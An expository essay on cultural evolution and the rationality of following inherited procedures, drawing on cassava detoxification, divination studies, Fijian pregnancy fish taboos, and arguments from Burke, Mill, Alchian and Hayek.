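# Following inherited procedures without understanding them

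## Why copying can stand in for thinking

People follow many procedures whose reasons they cannot give. A much-discussed example is the preparation of bitter cassava, a starchy root that contains enough cyanide to poison people slowly. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the liquid from the fibre and starch, and let the solids sit for two more days before baking them. This takes about a quarter of their day. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent stomach trouble, but leave enough cyanide to cause swollen necks and nerve damage years later.

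The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells this story in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), and a blog essay, The Scholar's Stage's *Tradition is smarter than you are*, reproduces long passages of it. Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who looks at the recipe critically. She concludes, sensibly enough, that its purpose is to remove the bitterness, leaves out some of the more laborious steps, and finds that the roots still taste fine. Now she has hours to spare for her children, and years or decades later the family falls ill. Her reasoning was sound as far as it went; the trouble is that taste was the only result she could check. Henrich's term for such cases is causal opacity: the steps of a procedure do not reveal what they do or why they matter. (Not everyone accepts cassava as evidence that people copy blindly. The cognitive scientists Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or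 a matter of taste?*, dispute that reading.)

An inherited procedure is a sequence of steps that a person learns from others and follows because it is the accepted way. People acquire these procedures through social learning, which is learning by observing others or being taught by them rather than finding out for oneself. Some people believe in inherited deliberation, the idea that such a procedure stores the results of earlier trial, selection or thought, so that following it replaces one's own deliberation.

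People follow the cassava recipe without understanding it, and possibly no one ever worked it out. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes someone who notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less, and uses a different plait to attach the sinew. The nephew copies all three features, although only the plait made the difference. As long as bows with the better plait reliably shoot farther, that plait spreads, and copying the thickness only adds noise. This is selective retention, in which people keep the variants that do better and drop the rest, whether or not they know why. The psychologist Donald T. Campbell summarized the mechanism as "blind variation and systematic selective retention".

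Some of the variation is close to blind. When firearms reached West Greenland, Inuit hunters found that a kayak veered off course before they could pick up and aim a gun. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to his stern, imitating a ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters copied him anyway, made cruder plates, and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates steadied the boat well enough to shoot from, and fifty years of small improvements turned them into the modern kayak keel.

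Cumulative culture arises when people keep improvements and build on them over generations, until the result exceeds what one person could invent. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) sets four conditions for it: someone changes a behaviour, others adopt the change through social learning, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats, producing further improvements. A behaviour that spreads once and then stays the same does not qualify. Meerkat pups, for example, learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs but do not build on the behaviour.

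### Deciding how long to think

None of this would matter much if thinking took no effort. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Lipman (1991) imagines a choice between 100 dollars and a payment that is 200 dollars if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The person choosing can see the number and knows what a prime is, so she has all the information she needs, but she can't tell which option is better without working it out.

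Another economist, Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, puts the difficulty into symbols. Let $P$ be the original problem, which is to choose the action $X$ with the highest payoff $\Pi(X)$. A person who spends $T$ units of effort on it, at a cost of $C$ per unit, arrives at an approximate answer $X(T)$. So she has a further problem, $F(P)$, which is to choose the amount of effort $T$ that makes

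$$E[\Pi(X(T))] - C\,T$$

as large as possible. In words, she should keep thinking until one more unit of effort would cost more than the improvement she expects from it.

That advice is good but hard to follow, because she has to know how much another hour of thought would improve her answer, and she mostly learns that by thinking for another hour. Solving $F(P)$ also takes effort. Taking that effort into account creates a third problem, how much effort to spend on deciding how much effort to spend, and the third creates a fourth. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022) gives the example of a person who wants to know how much to save for retirement, so she needs a method for deciding, and then a way of picking that method. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this difficulty Hamlet's problem, the problem of knowing that one has thought enough and that it is time to act.

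People do stop deliberating, but it is hard to justify stopping at one point rather than another, because finding the justification would itself take thought. Conlisk suggests that economists model $P$ and $F(P)$ and ignore the rest, which is a reasonable way to run a research programme but doesn't answer the question. *Defeasible Decisions* proposes accepting a less than optimal choice at the highest level. Lipman shows mathematically that if the sequence is carried past every finite level, it settles on a model that contains all the person's options together with all her ways of thinking further about them. But the theorist carries the sequence that far, not the person, and Thorstad objects that the higher the levels go, the less the resulting problem resembles anything that people with limited minds face.

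Conlisk's model also has a term, $X_0$, for a rule of thumb that a person can use without deliberation. He says little about where it comes from ("perhaps a simple adaptive response to experience"). An inherited procedure could serve as $X_0$, and it has a much longer history behind it than one person's experience. A girl who learns to prepare cassava by helping her mother follows the steps in order. She never has to solve $P$, or the further problem $F(P)$ of how long to think about $P$.

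Metareasoning is the choice of how to reason. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), an agent can optimise this choice itself, online, or evolution or development can optimise it offline. Inherited procedures add another offline source, the trials of earlier generations.

Following a recipe lets a cook avoid the regress of deciding how to decide only if she doesn't ask whether to follow it. Once she weighs following it against working things out herself, she has a new decision to make, which takes its own time and effort, and the regress returns. It remains disputed whether following a recipe without weighing the alternative can be rational or is merely convenient.

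### An example with numbers

Suppose success at some task is worth 20. Working the task out alone takes effort worth 4 and succeeds 70% of the time, so it nets 0.7 × 20 − 4 = 10 on average. Copying the local custom takes no effort and succeeds with probability $q$, so it nets $20q$ on average. Copying therefore does better on average whenever the custom succeeds more than half the time.

At $q$ = 0.6 the thinker finds the right answer more often than the copier but ends up with 10 to the copier's 12, because thinking uses up part of what she gains. The economist Frank Knight had this sort of case in mind in 1921 when he wrote, in a line Thorstad quotes, that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational".

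More generally, if thinking succeeds with probability $p$, costs $C$, and success is worth $V$, copying wins when

$$q > p - \frac{C}{V}.$$

If the stakes rise from 20 to 200 and everything else stays the same, the custom has to be right more than 68% of the time to beat thinking, almost as often as the thinker. High stakes are therefore a reason to think if thinking works, but with an opaque procedure it may not. If the lone thinker would succeed only 20% of the time, a custom that is also right 20% of the time beats her even at the higher stakes. In these terms, the Tukanoan mother misjudged $p$. She thought she was good at a problem she was bad at, and she could not have discovered her mistake by taste.

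Copying saves deliberation, but it may take a lot of labour. If the custom takes 3 units more work than the thinker's own solution, it has to be right more than 65% of the time to be the better choice. The extra work also tempts people to skip steps.

All of this assumes that the person knows $q$. Suppose instead she thinks the custom is equally likely to work 90% of the time or 30% of the time. Copying without investigating is then worth 12 on average. If she could find out which was true, she would copy the good custom (worth 18) and otherwise think for herself (worth 10), for an average of 14. Finding out is therefore worth 2 to her, and if the effort would outweigh that gain, she should copy without investigating. The calculation also assumes that she has some basis for the 90% and 30% estimates.

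A learner can't always discover what a procedure does by watching its results. Henrich points out that people learning to process cassava would have seen few if any poisonings, because the technique works. If it had failed, the harm would have come years after the meals that caused it.

She could instead go by how many people hold each belief. *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which that is a good idea. In its model, each newcomer picks a member of the previous generation at random and adopts that person's belief with a probability that depends on how well it fits the newcomer's own small stock of evidence. If an unlimited number of people do this, the share who hold a belief comes to equal the probability that an ideal reasoner would give it after seeing everybody's evidence. The belief's popularity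 would then be $q$. In one experiment, 600 people in three chains of ten generations classified imaginary gems after seeing noisy test results and earlier classifications, and a substantial part of their behaviour fitted the model.

Copying can stand in for thinking when each person in the chain tests the belief a little before adopting it and sees what predecessors truly think. If people adopt a practice without testing it, a thousand followers may provide no more evidence for it than one. A population also gains nothing if the only advantage of copying is that it saves the effort of learning. In the models that Boyd and colleagues summarise, copiers multiply until many of them are copying other copiers, whose information goes back to someone who learned under conditions that no longer hold. By then, copying is no more beneficial than learning for oneself.

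### Four questions about a custom's history

Someone who can't observe how often a custom works has to infer it from what selected the custom, for whose benefit and under which conditions, and how faithfully people passed it on.

If a way of preparing food spread because the families who used it stayed healthy, its spread is evidence about health. But customs also spread because a prestigious person happened to have them, or because they are easy to remember. Boyd and colleagues think heavy reliance on copying is usually adaptive, but they acknowledge these other causes. They question what Michael Jordan, who advertised underwear, really knows about it. They also note that a mental bias too weak to detect in any one person's decisions can have very strong effects in laboratory experiments where people learn from one another in a chain over several "generations".

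Even when selection favours what works, a custom could get steadily better at something that does its followers no good. Mesoudi and Thornton count as an improvement whatever people's own faculties of evaluation favour, which includes more attractive clothes as well as sharper blades. They allow that a practice may succeed culturally while harming its followers' reproduction.

Selection also preserves only what worked under the conditions in which it took place. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, studied this by placing 1,093 people in twelve artificial cultures of six generations each. Participants chose baits, caught fish, and left written advice for the next generation. The experimenters passed advice on with a probability proportional to how well its writer had chosen. Participants didn't know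 about this selection, and the prices they saw for their fish carried no useful information. In half the cultures, each bait caught the same fish in every generation, while in the other half the pairings reversed each generation.

In the stable worlds, 95.5% of the final messages named a bait and only 23.6% named a fish. People there passed on a procedure, and bait choices improved slightly over the generations. In the changing worlds, 78.7% of the final messages named a fish, which gave the next person a goal but not a way to reach it. Baits still appeared in 79.8% of them, mostly in reports of which bait caught what, but these were often out of date by the time anyone read them. Choices there did not reliably improve. The result supports the general idea that ready-made procedures suit steady conditions, but the experimenters supplied a selection process that rewarded the right thing, which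 real customs are not guaranteed to have.

Small copying errors accumulate as a procedure is passed on. If each learner gets each step of a five-step procedure right 98% of the time, the whole procedure survives one handover about 90% of the time. After ten handovers in a single line, with nobody correcting mistakes, it is intact only about 36% of the time. Something must keep the steps accurate, and researchers disagree about what. Teaching is an obvious candidate for skills too opaque to learn by watching, but *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge* reports that some anthropologists think teaching is rare or absent in small-scale societies, while others consider it a human universal.

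A practice can also survive after people forget the reasons for it. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* supposes, as an example, that handshaking began as a way to show that neither person carried a weapon. Teachers tend to pass on only the instruction to shake hands, so after enough generations everyone knows that it is the right thing to do but no one can say what it was for. People who don't know the reason for a norm find it easier to drop, whether it has outlived its use or still matters.

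## Early arguments for trusting custom, 1790 to 1960

The Irish-born politician Edmund Burke made the best-known early argument for keeping customs that people cannot justify. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he attacked the French revolutionaries for trying to rebuild a state from first principles. He wrote that the English are afraid to let each man live on "his own private stock of reason" because they suspect that this stock is small, and that people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital" of nations and ages.

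Burke's defense of custom is an early version of inherited deliberation. He called a society's accumulated opinions "prejudices", meaning opinions that people hold before examining them, and claimed that the English cherish them more the longer they have lasted and the more widely they have prevailed. He also thought prejudice useful in an emergency because it spares a person from hesitating at the moment of decision, and so offers a practical way to know when to stop thinking.

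Burke wrote little about how a society's inherited opinions come to include good ones and exclude bad ones. His test was long use. He urged great caution before pulling down an institution that had served society tolerably well for ages, since schemes that begin pleasantly often end badly. Presumably, people would have noticed the harm from a bad institution by then and abandoned it. Burke also argued that society is a contract joining the living to the dead and the unborn, but this argument concerns what people owe their ancestors and would hold even if those ancestors knew very little.

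The philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham mocked the appeal to ancestors in *The Book of Fallacies* (1824). He argued that an old man usually has more experience than a young one, but an earlier generation has less than a later one, which can add its own experience to what it inherits. He therefore called the wisdom of old times "the wisdom of the cradle". This argument is strong against keeping a custom because its founders were wise. It is weaker against keeping a custom because it has been used for a long time, since people who have followed a custom for three centuries have also tested it for three centuries. But long use is evidence for a custom only if people could have dropped it when it failed.

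In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill agreed that it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before us, but he objected to following a custom merely because it is the custom. Earlier people's experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, the custom may not suit a person with unusual circumstances or an unusual character. Mill added that people who follow custom without choosing get no practice in judging, which would be a loss even if the custom were always right. He wanted people to be free to try different ways of living at their own risk, so that others could see how they turned out.

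The English essayist G. K. Chesterton asked for less trust in custom than Burke did. In *The Thing* (1929), he imagined a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use in it. A more intelligent reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he can explain its use. Chesterton argued that somebody put the fence up for a reason, and that nobody can judge that reason without knowing it.

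Chesterton treats the fence as evidence of its builder's reasoning, not as a product of selection. That suits a law or an actual fence, but not the Greenland kayak keel, whose shape came partly from young hunters' embarrassment. If nobody designed a procedure, there may be no original reason to find. Chesterton's test can also be too easy. Henrich's Tukanoan mother would pass it because she can name a use for the cassava recipe, though not the one that matters.

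### Selection without foresight

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the American economist Armen Alchian described how good practices can prevail even when nobody understands them. He was arguing against the assumption that firms maximise their profits. A firm that cannot foresee the future faces a range of possible outcomes for each option, and because the ranges overlap, it cannot know which option will be most profitable. But firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking.

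He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They are lucky, though an observer might call them wise. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed course.

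Managers of real firms also copy whatever successful firms have in common. Alchian thought that many apparently irrational business conventions, such as standard mark-ups and accounting ratios, were "codified imitations of observed success". Copying also appeals to managers because it spares them decisions that would be inexcusable if they went wrong. In this scheme, selection by profit favours good rules because bad ones cost money.

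However, they favour rules that are good only in a limited sense. A firm survives by doing better than its actual competitors, and even if all the runners in a race loaf, one of them wins. Alchian also compared trial and error to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of its rock, but it might have to climb down before it could reach the top of the mound. When conditions change, success may depend on being willing to abandon the rule at the right time, which imitation does not teach.

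Alchian warned against reading too much into survival, and his warning applies to Burke's trust in old prejudices. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years a hundred-odd pairs are still playing, and if their heirs carry on, a dozen or so will be playing after a thousand years. The share of pairs that remain falls only with the square root of the number of tosses, so a hundred times as many tosses leave a tenth as many pairs. Those families would have a thousand-year-old tradition of coin-tossing that survived by luck rather than skill. Alchian wrote that nobody can infer anything from the age of a business without knowing how many businesses started and what risks they ran.

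A custom's age is evidence that it is useful only if people abandon useless customs faster than useful ones. Suppose that in each generation people abandon a useful custom with probability 5% and a useless one with probability 20%. After ten generations, about 60% of the useful customs and 11% of the useless ones survive, so age is fairly good evidence that a custom is useful. But if people started ten useless customs for every useful one, about 64% of the surviving customs would be useless.

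Alchian also argued that asking people why they follow a practice may reveal little about why it is common. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour will still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm will come to use less labour. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists value Alchian's article for reviving evolutionary thinking in economics, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation, which he was trying to do without.

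Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, extended this kind of reasoning to morals and institutions in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He held that people constantly benefit from knowledge they do not have. In his view, their habits, tools and institutions are adaptations to past experience, formed through the "selective elimination of less suitable conduct". Someone who follows an inherited rule benefits from that experience without being able to state it. This selection happens when people imitate successful individuals and groups, and when groups with better rules prosper at the expense of others.

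Hayek acknowledged that some habits outlast their usefulness and become obstacles. He preferred rules that people enforce by social pressure rather than by law, because individuals can then break a rule if they think it is worth the disapproval, and neighbouring groups can follow somewhat different rules and compare results. On this point he was close to Mill. But selection is weaker in his account than in Alchian's, because a firm that runs out of money closes, while a society can keep a bad rule for a very long time. Outsiders who admire a successful society also have to guess which of its many rules made it successful. A rule that strengthens a group may also harm many of its members.

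### The caribou hunters

In his 1957 article *Divination: A New Perspective*, Omar Khayyam Moore tried to identify the hidden benefit of a particular ritual. Naskapi and Montagnais hunters in Labrador and Quebec heated an animal's shoulder blade over a fire until it cracked, then read the cracks and burnt spots as a map of where to hunt. Anthropologists had usually explained such rites by their effects on people's feelings or on group solidarity. Moore suggested that this one might help hunters find caribou, because the cracks sent them in random directions.

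Suppose, for example, that the herd is in one of two valleys, and a hunt succeeds if the hunter picks the right one. A hunter would naturally return to the valley where the last hunt succeeded. But if caribou that have met hunters in a valley avoid it 80% of the time, a hunter who always returns succeeds on only 20% of his trips. A hunter who chooses by a random crack in a bone succeeds on 50%, wherever the caribou go.

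| How the hunter chooses a valley | Success if caribou avoid the last hunting place 80% of the time | Success if caribou stay there 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns to the last success | 20% | 80% |
| Always follows the bone | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the bone on half his trips, otherwise returns | 35% | 65% |

In a passage that The Scholar's Stage quotes, Henrich retells the story and compares it to Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player should choose at random, since the opponent can exploit any pattern.

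The bone helps the hunter only under certain conditions. The caribou have to avoid places where people have hunted; if they stay put, the bone makes him worse off. They also have to be able to adapt to whatever he does. If they only avoid the last place he hunted, he could switch valleys on every trip and succeed 80% of the time, which is better than he can do with the bone. Random choice is the best policy only if the caribou would learn to anticipate the switching too. He also has to obey the bone, because he becomes more predictable each time he overrules it in favour of a familiar place.

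Moore put the idea forward as a possibility and had little evidence for it. He relied on the theory of games and on the anthropologist Frank Speck's description of the rite, published in 1935, and he had no records comparing the success of hunters who used the bones with that of hunters who did not. In Barrett and Doughty's (1999) summary of his account, in *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making*, people used the technique when caribou were scarce and the community was in danger. That timing doesn't show whether the bones helped. Hunters might have been short of caribou because they kept returning to the same places, in which case choosing at random could help, or because they had lost track of the herds, in which case a random guess would be no better or worse than any other.

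The idea was popular all the same. Vollweiler and Sanchez (1983), in *Divination*, list reprints of Moore's article and a series of introductory textbooks that discussed it over twenty-six years. They rejected the idea, arguing that hunters do not randomise their behaviour and that caribou populations do not rise and fall with human hunting. They also found no evidence from other societies that random devices in divination lead people to randomise how they get food. Instead, people steer the results, openly or without admitting it, towards what they would have chosen anyway.

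The point about caribou populations is the least damaging of these, because caribou could avoid a valley without any change in their total number. But if hunters do not choose at random, there is no random choice for Moore to explain. The range of questions people put to the bones and other oracles also counts against him, because being unpredictable does not help with a question about the weather. A museum catalogue entry, RRN's *shoulder blade*, quotes an account of the Lake St. John Montagnais, who consulted oracles about the weather, illness and personal matters as well as hunting.

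### Why people overrate divination

Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, propose that people keep using divination, such as reading cracks, because they want accurate information and overestimate how well it works. They point out that ancient Greek generals repeated the rites before important decisions, though they could have stopped at the first favourable answer if the aim were only to raise morale. Hong (2025), in *Divination*, argues that theories about its social functions, such as settling disputes or strengthening a ruler, depend on people already finding it credible.

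The 2021 article draws on four months of fieldwork among the Yi and the Wa, two farming peoples in southwestern China. Of 76 villagers, 96% said that some diviners were better than others. The Yi can also check a diviner's result. One diviner reads the bubbles in egg yolk and water to decide which animal a sick person should sacrifice. If the client has doubts, another burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks to predict whether the sacrifice will work. If the sign is bad, the client starts again. When the researchers asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works, the average answer was 64%, and only 9% said never.

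To explain such answers, Hong and Henrich simulated generations of people who learn from their own experience, from what others report and from what others do. Each person's belief is a running tally of successes and failures, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the estimated success rate is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The method's true success rate was 10%. People who began with almost no opinion ended up estimating 11% on average. When everyone started life with a moderate intuition that such methods work, the average estimate was 22%, and with a strong intuition it was 34%. Experience never removed this error, because each new generation started with the same intuition.

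Silence about failures has a similar effect. Suppose 100 people consult a diviner, 10 get a correct answer, and 60% of the other 90 say nothing about it. A listener hears of 10 successes and 36 failures, and concludes that the method works about 22% of the time. Onlookers can also misread a decision to pay. If recovery is worth five times the diviner's fee, it makes sense to pay for any method with more than a 20% chance of working, but an onlooker who sees a neighbour pay may wrongly assume that the neighbour is confident it will work.

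The simulated people do not ask whether the method beats chance, which is a strong assumption but a plausible one for illness, since many patients recover anyway. Real diviners and their clients may still pay attention to results. *Instrumentality, empiricism, and rationality in Nuosu divination* (Hong and Henrich, 2025) describes practitioners among the Nuosu, a Yi people, who evaluate outcomes and refine their methods over time.

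A ritual could survive because people overrate it and still do some good by accident. To show that it spread because of its benefit, one would have to find it where that benefit is available and not elsewhere. Henrich offers one case of this kind, based on anthropologist Michael Dove's work. Kantu farmers in Borneo choose their plots by the species, location and calls of birds. Without this guidance, they tend to think that a recently flooded place is unlikely to flood again, and to crowd into places where a neighbour has had a good harvest. Following the birds scatters the plots and makes a general crop failure less likely. This explanation avoids the problem with the caribou one because the farmers have no opponent to outguess.

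Henrich adds that bird augury has spread since rice arrived in the seventeenth century, and is missing or undeveloped among local foragers, recent adopters of rice farming and people who irrigate. This is better evidence than Moore had, but augury might have the same distribution if it had spread with one way of growing rice, as songs or house styles might. A more direct test would compare the harvests of farmers who obey the birds with those of neighbours who ignore them.

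## Field evidence from cassava and food taboos, 1980s to 2019

Recipes are easier than divination to check for hidden benefits, because a chemist can measure how much poison remains after each step. In the 1980s the anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues took these measurements for the bitter cassava that Tukanoan women prepare.

Cassava roots hold most of their cyanide in a compound called linamarin. They also contain an enzyme that breaks linamarin down, but the two are in separate compartments of the root's cells. According to *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava*, pounding or crushing is the most effective way to remove linamarin, because it bursts the compartments and lets the enzyme reach the linamarin.

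Tukanoan women break the cells open when they grate the roots. They wash out the liquid and boil it into a drink, and after the two-day wait they bake the starch and fibre into bread. Dufour's team found that the cyanide dropped at every stage, until the amount was negligible.

Measurements from Brazil show how hard it would be for a cook to work out what each processing step does. *Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* reports cyanide levels for a dry flour made by grinding, pressing and roasting the roots.

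| Stage | Cyanide (mg per kg) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh root | 160 | 100% |
| After grinding | 149 | 93% |
| After pressing | 68 | 43% |
| After roasting | 5 | 3% |

Grinding does almost nothing by itself, but if crushing lets the enzyme work, much of the later steps' effect probably depends on it. A cook who dropped grinding because it achieved so little would be making a mistake, even if she had measured its effect in a laboratory.

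### Two ways to get poisoned

A large dose of cyanide causes acute poisoning, with vomiting and diarrhoea. People can learn to avoid this for themselves because the roots taste bitter and the illness follows the meal. The family of Henrich's imagined mother suffers chronic poisoning, which comes from smaller doses over many years. It can cause swollen necks, nerve damage, paralysis of the legs and a weakened immune system.

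The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, a teaching page built around Henrich's chapter on cassava, reprints his claim that societies in the Americas have relied on bitter varieties for thousands of years without any sign of chronic poisoning. African communities, who received the plant only about four centuries ago, have had epidemics of paralysis. Henrich reasons that since nobody could see the benefit of the last processing steps, Tukanoan cooks must keep them out of faith in what earlier generations did. He concludes that natural selection has favoured people who often put such faith ahead of their own intuitions.

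This argument by elimination works only if the cooks have no other reason to carry on. Mercier and Morin emailed Dufour to ask whether the last steps change how the bread tastes, and she replied that they do. The wait improves fermentation, which gives the bread a better texture and a taste more like sourdough, and people often commented on how well a particular woman made bread. She described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort".

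Mercier and Morin conclude that processing cassava doesn't require blind copying. On their account, the early steps are laborious but obviously useful, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The final step only requires leaving the dough alone for two days to get nicer bread, which is no stranger than spending hours caramelising onions.

This explains the wait better than it explains the grating and washing. If Henrich is right that boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, neither can be the reason women spend hours on the other steps. The reason could be bread, since a woman who only boiled her roots would be serving a different dish, and her family would notice. Wilson and Dufour (2017) report in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* that Tukanoan women choose a variety of cassava mainly for the food they intend to make from it. So part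 of the quarter of the day that Henrich counts as detoxification is also breadmaking.

The women could avoid much of the danger by growing available, less toxic varieties. In *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, Wilson and Dufour (2002) tested whether the toxic varieties yield more, and in a 2017 chapter they concluded that higher yields may explain the preference. Yet the women now show little concern about yield. Wilson and Dufour suggest that they have only recently been able to worry less about it, because earlier growers selected plants that yield enough. If so, the reasons people give for the practice differ from the reason it is common, as with Alchian's businessmen.

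### Acquired and universal tastes

Even if Tukanoans like the sour bread, they may like it because they grew up with it. Dufour called their taste for it "a strong cultural preference". Mercier and Morin accept that Tukanoans might have kept up the wait because of conformist bias and learned to enjoy the result afterwards. Conformist bias is a tendency to adopt the majority's practice more often than the majority's share of the group would predict.

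They propose a test in which researchers would bake bread from cassava that had stood for a few days and from cassava that had not, then offer both to people from various cultures. If most people preferred the bread made from rested cassava, including those who had never eaten cassava, taste could have led cooks to let it stand without any faith in tradition. If only people raised on that bread preferred it, their preference would probably come from the custom, and Henrich's account of why the custom lasted would still be possible.

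A universal preference would not explain how the wait began, but it could help explain why cooks kept it. Fermentation can make cassava safer as well as sourer. In a Brazilian flour made from fermented roots, the cyanide content fell from 321 to 64 milligrams per kilogram by the end of fermentation. Cooks who kept whatever tasted best could therefore have ended up with safer bread by accident. This would still be selective retention, and cooks would still not understand everything the recipe did, but nobody would have had to copy it blindly.

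Henrich's argument can also be tested chemically. If the wait matters for health, bread baked without it should contain enough cyanide to do harm. The Brazilian dry flour reached 5 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram through pressing and roasting, without a long wait. Tukanoan roots and bread may behave differently, so the test should compare rested and unrested Tukanoan bread after baking.

In 1998 the biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman published an analysis of spice use in 4,578 recipes from traditional cookbooks around the world. As Henrich retells it, the most common spices are also the most effective against bacteria, and people in hotter climates, where food spoils faster, use more of them. Cooks also seem to add spices in ways that preserve this effect. They cook onions and garlic, which still kill bacteria after heating, but add cilantro fresh, since heat may weaken its effect.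 Billing and Sherman suggested that less successful families imitated the cooking of healthier ones.

The pattern would also fit other explanations. Neighbouring peoples borrow recipes from one another, so thousands of recipes provide far fewer independent tests. Hot countries also differ from cold ones in wealth and in which plants grow there. Indian cooks may use more spices than Norwegian ones partly because they have more spices available.

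Chilli at least shows that people can acquire a taste for something they would naturally avoid. Its active ingredient sets off a pain channel, and babies and many adults dislike it. The psychologist Paul Rozin found that children in the Mexican highlands come to enjoy it gradually, without anyone forcing them. People can come to like what a tradition requires by following it, so taste and tradition are not always rival explanations.

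### Giving up good fish in Fiji

Pregnant and breastfeeding women on Yasawa Island in Fiji follow food taboos against fish that they otherwise prize, so taste can't explain the taboos. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied these taboos in three villages of 100 to 250 people, who get most of their protein from the reef.

The danger there is ciguatera, a form of fish poisoning. A microscopic organism that grows on seaweed and dead coral produces the toxins, which build up along the food chain and reach their highest levels in large predatory fish. Sufferers have joint pain and diarrhoea, and many feel cold things as hot. The toxins can also harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. Most fish of the risky species are harmless, and only expensive laboratory tests can identify the toxic ones. Of 60 randomly chosen adults, 58% said they had had fish poisoning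 at least once. The worst symptoms lasted about a week on average.

The researchers read mothers a list of 17 foods and asked which ones were taboo. They had included five animals as toxic: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. At least 87% of the mothers said each of these was taboo in pregnancy, while fewer than 5% named staples such as yams and cassava. When women listed taboo foods without prompting, most also named red snapper, another fish well known for carrying toxins.

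If women had picked five of the 17 foods at random, the chance of picking exactly those five would have been 1 in 6,188, so luck is very unlikely to explain the match. But the match doesn't show that women avoid the fish without knowing why, because villagers might have noticed which fish make people ill.

When women start breastfeeding, the share who avoid shark drops from 87% to 52%, and the share who avoid sea turtle drops from 90% to 30%. Henrich and Henrich suggest this is because shark and turtle are the least toxic of the five and a nursing mother needs more food, though they admit they thought of this explanation afterwards. The toxins may also do less harm to an infant than to a foetus.

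To test whether the taboos reduce poisoning, the researchers collected histories covering 269 pregnancies from 75 women and compared how often the same women had fish poisoning at different times of their lives.

| Period of a woman's life | Poisonings per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 | |
| Whole pregnancy | 0.043 | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31% |
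| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61% |

Henrich and Henrich summarise this as a 30% reduction during pregnancy and a 60% reduction during breastfeeding. The lower figure for pregnancy fits the last 28 weeks. Those weeks make the fairer comparison because many women find the smell of all fish disgusting in the first three months and would eat less fish anyway.

These percentages rest on few cases. The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. Multiplying out the averages gives roughly 9 poisonings during pregnancy and 10 during breastfeeding, compared with about 14 and 25 at the ordinary rate. The women were also recalling events from years earlier. Most said the community would be angry with a woman who broke the taboos, so some may have preferred to forget a poisoning from a forbidden fish.

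Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that the rates do not prove that the taboos caused the reduction. The best comparison would be between women who keep the taboos and women who don't, but hardly anyone admits to breaking them. Women might also have eaten less fish for other reasons, although nearly all of them reported craving it, and nursing mothers have larger appetites than usual.

### How women learn the taboos

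When the researchers asked how women had learned what to avoid, 77% mentioned their mothers, 61% their grandmothers and 37% their mothers-in-law. Only 4% mentioned direct experience, and those women had all learned from other people as well. This is good evidence of social learning, though mothers can pass on the reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself.

Women agreed much more on the taboos than on the reasons for them. In Henrich and Henrich's *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, some said that eating shark gives the baby rough skin and that eating moray eel gives it smelly joints. Many did not know what would happen if they broke a taboo, since they had never met anyone who had, and some thought that nothing would. Henrich and Henrich infer that women learn the rule before any reason for it.

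But the women do know about some of the danger. Fijians have a category of "poison fish", which includes moray eel, barracuda, rock cod and red snapper, and most women mentioned it when listing what they avoid. Villagers also blamed these fish most often for their own poisonings. A woman who knows that barracuda can make her ill for a week has a reason to avoid it while pregnant, apart from tradition. Shark and sea turtle are better evidence for Henrich and Henrich's argument, because villagers do not class them as poison fish and yet avoid them in pregnancy. Many women also use a category of "sliced fish", meaning fish so big that they have to be cut up with a bush knife. Avoiding these happens to be sensible, because the toxin builds up in large predators.

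About a fifth of the women also named freshwater eel as a food to avoid, which looks like a moray but carries no such poison. These women agreed with the majority on 87% of the other foods, compared with 93% for the other women, which suggests that they had learned the taboos less well and filled the gaps by guessing from resemblance. Fewer women would make this mistake if they understood what makes a moray dangerous.

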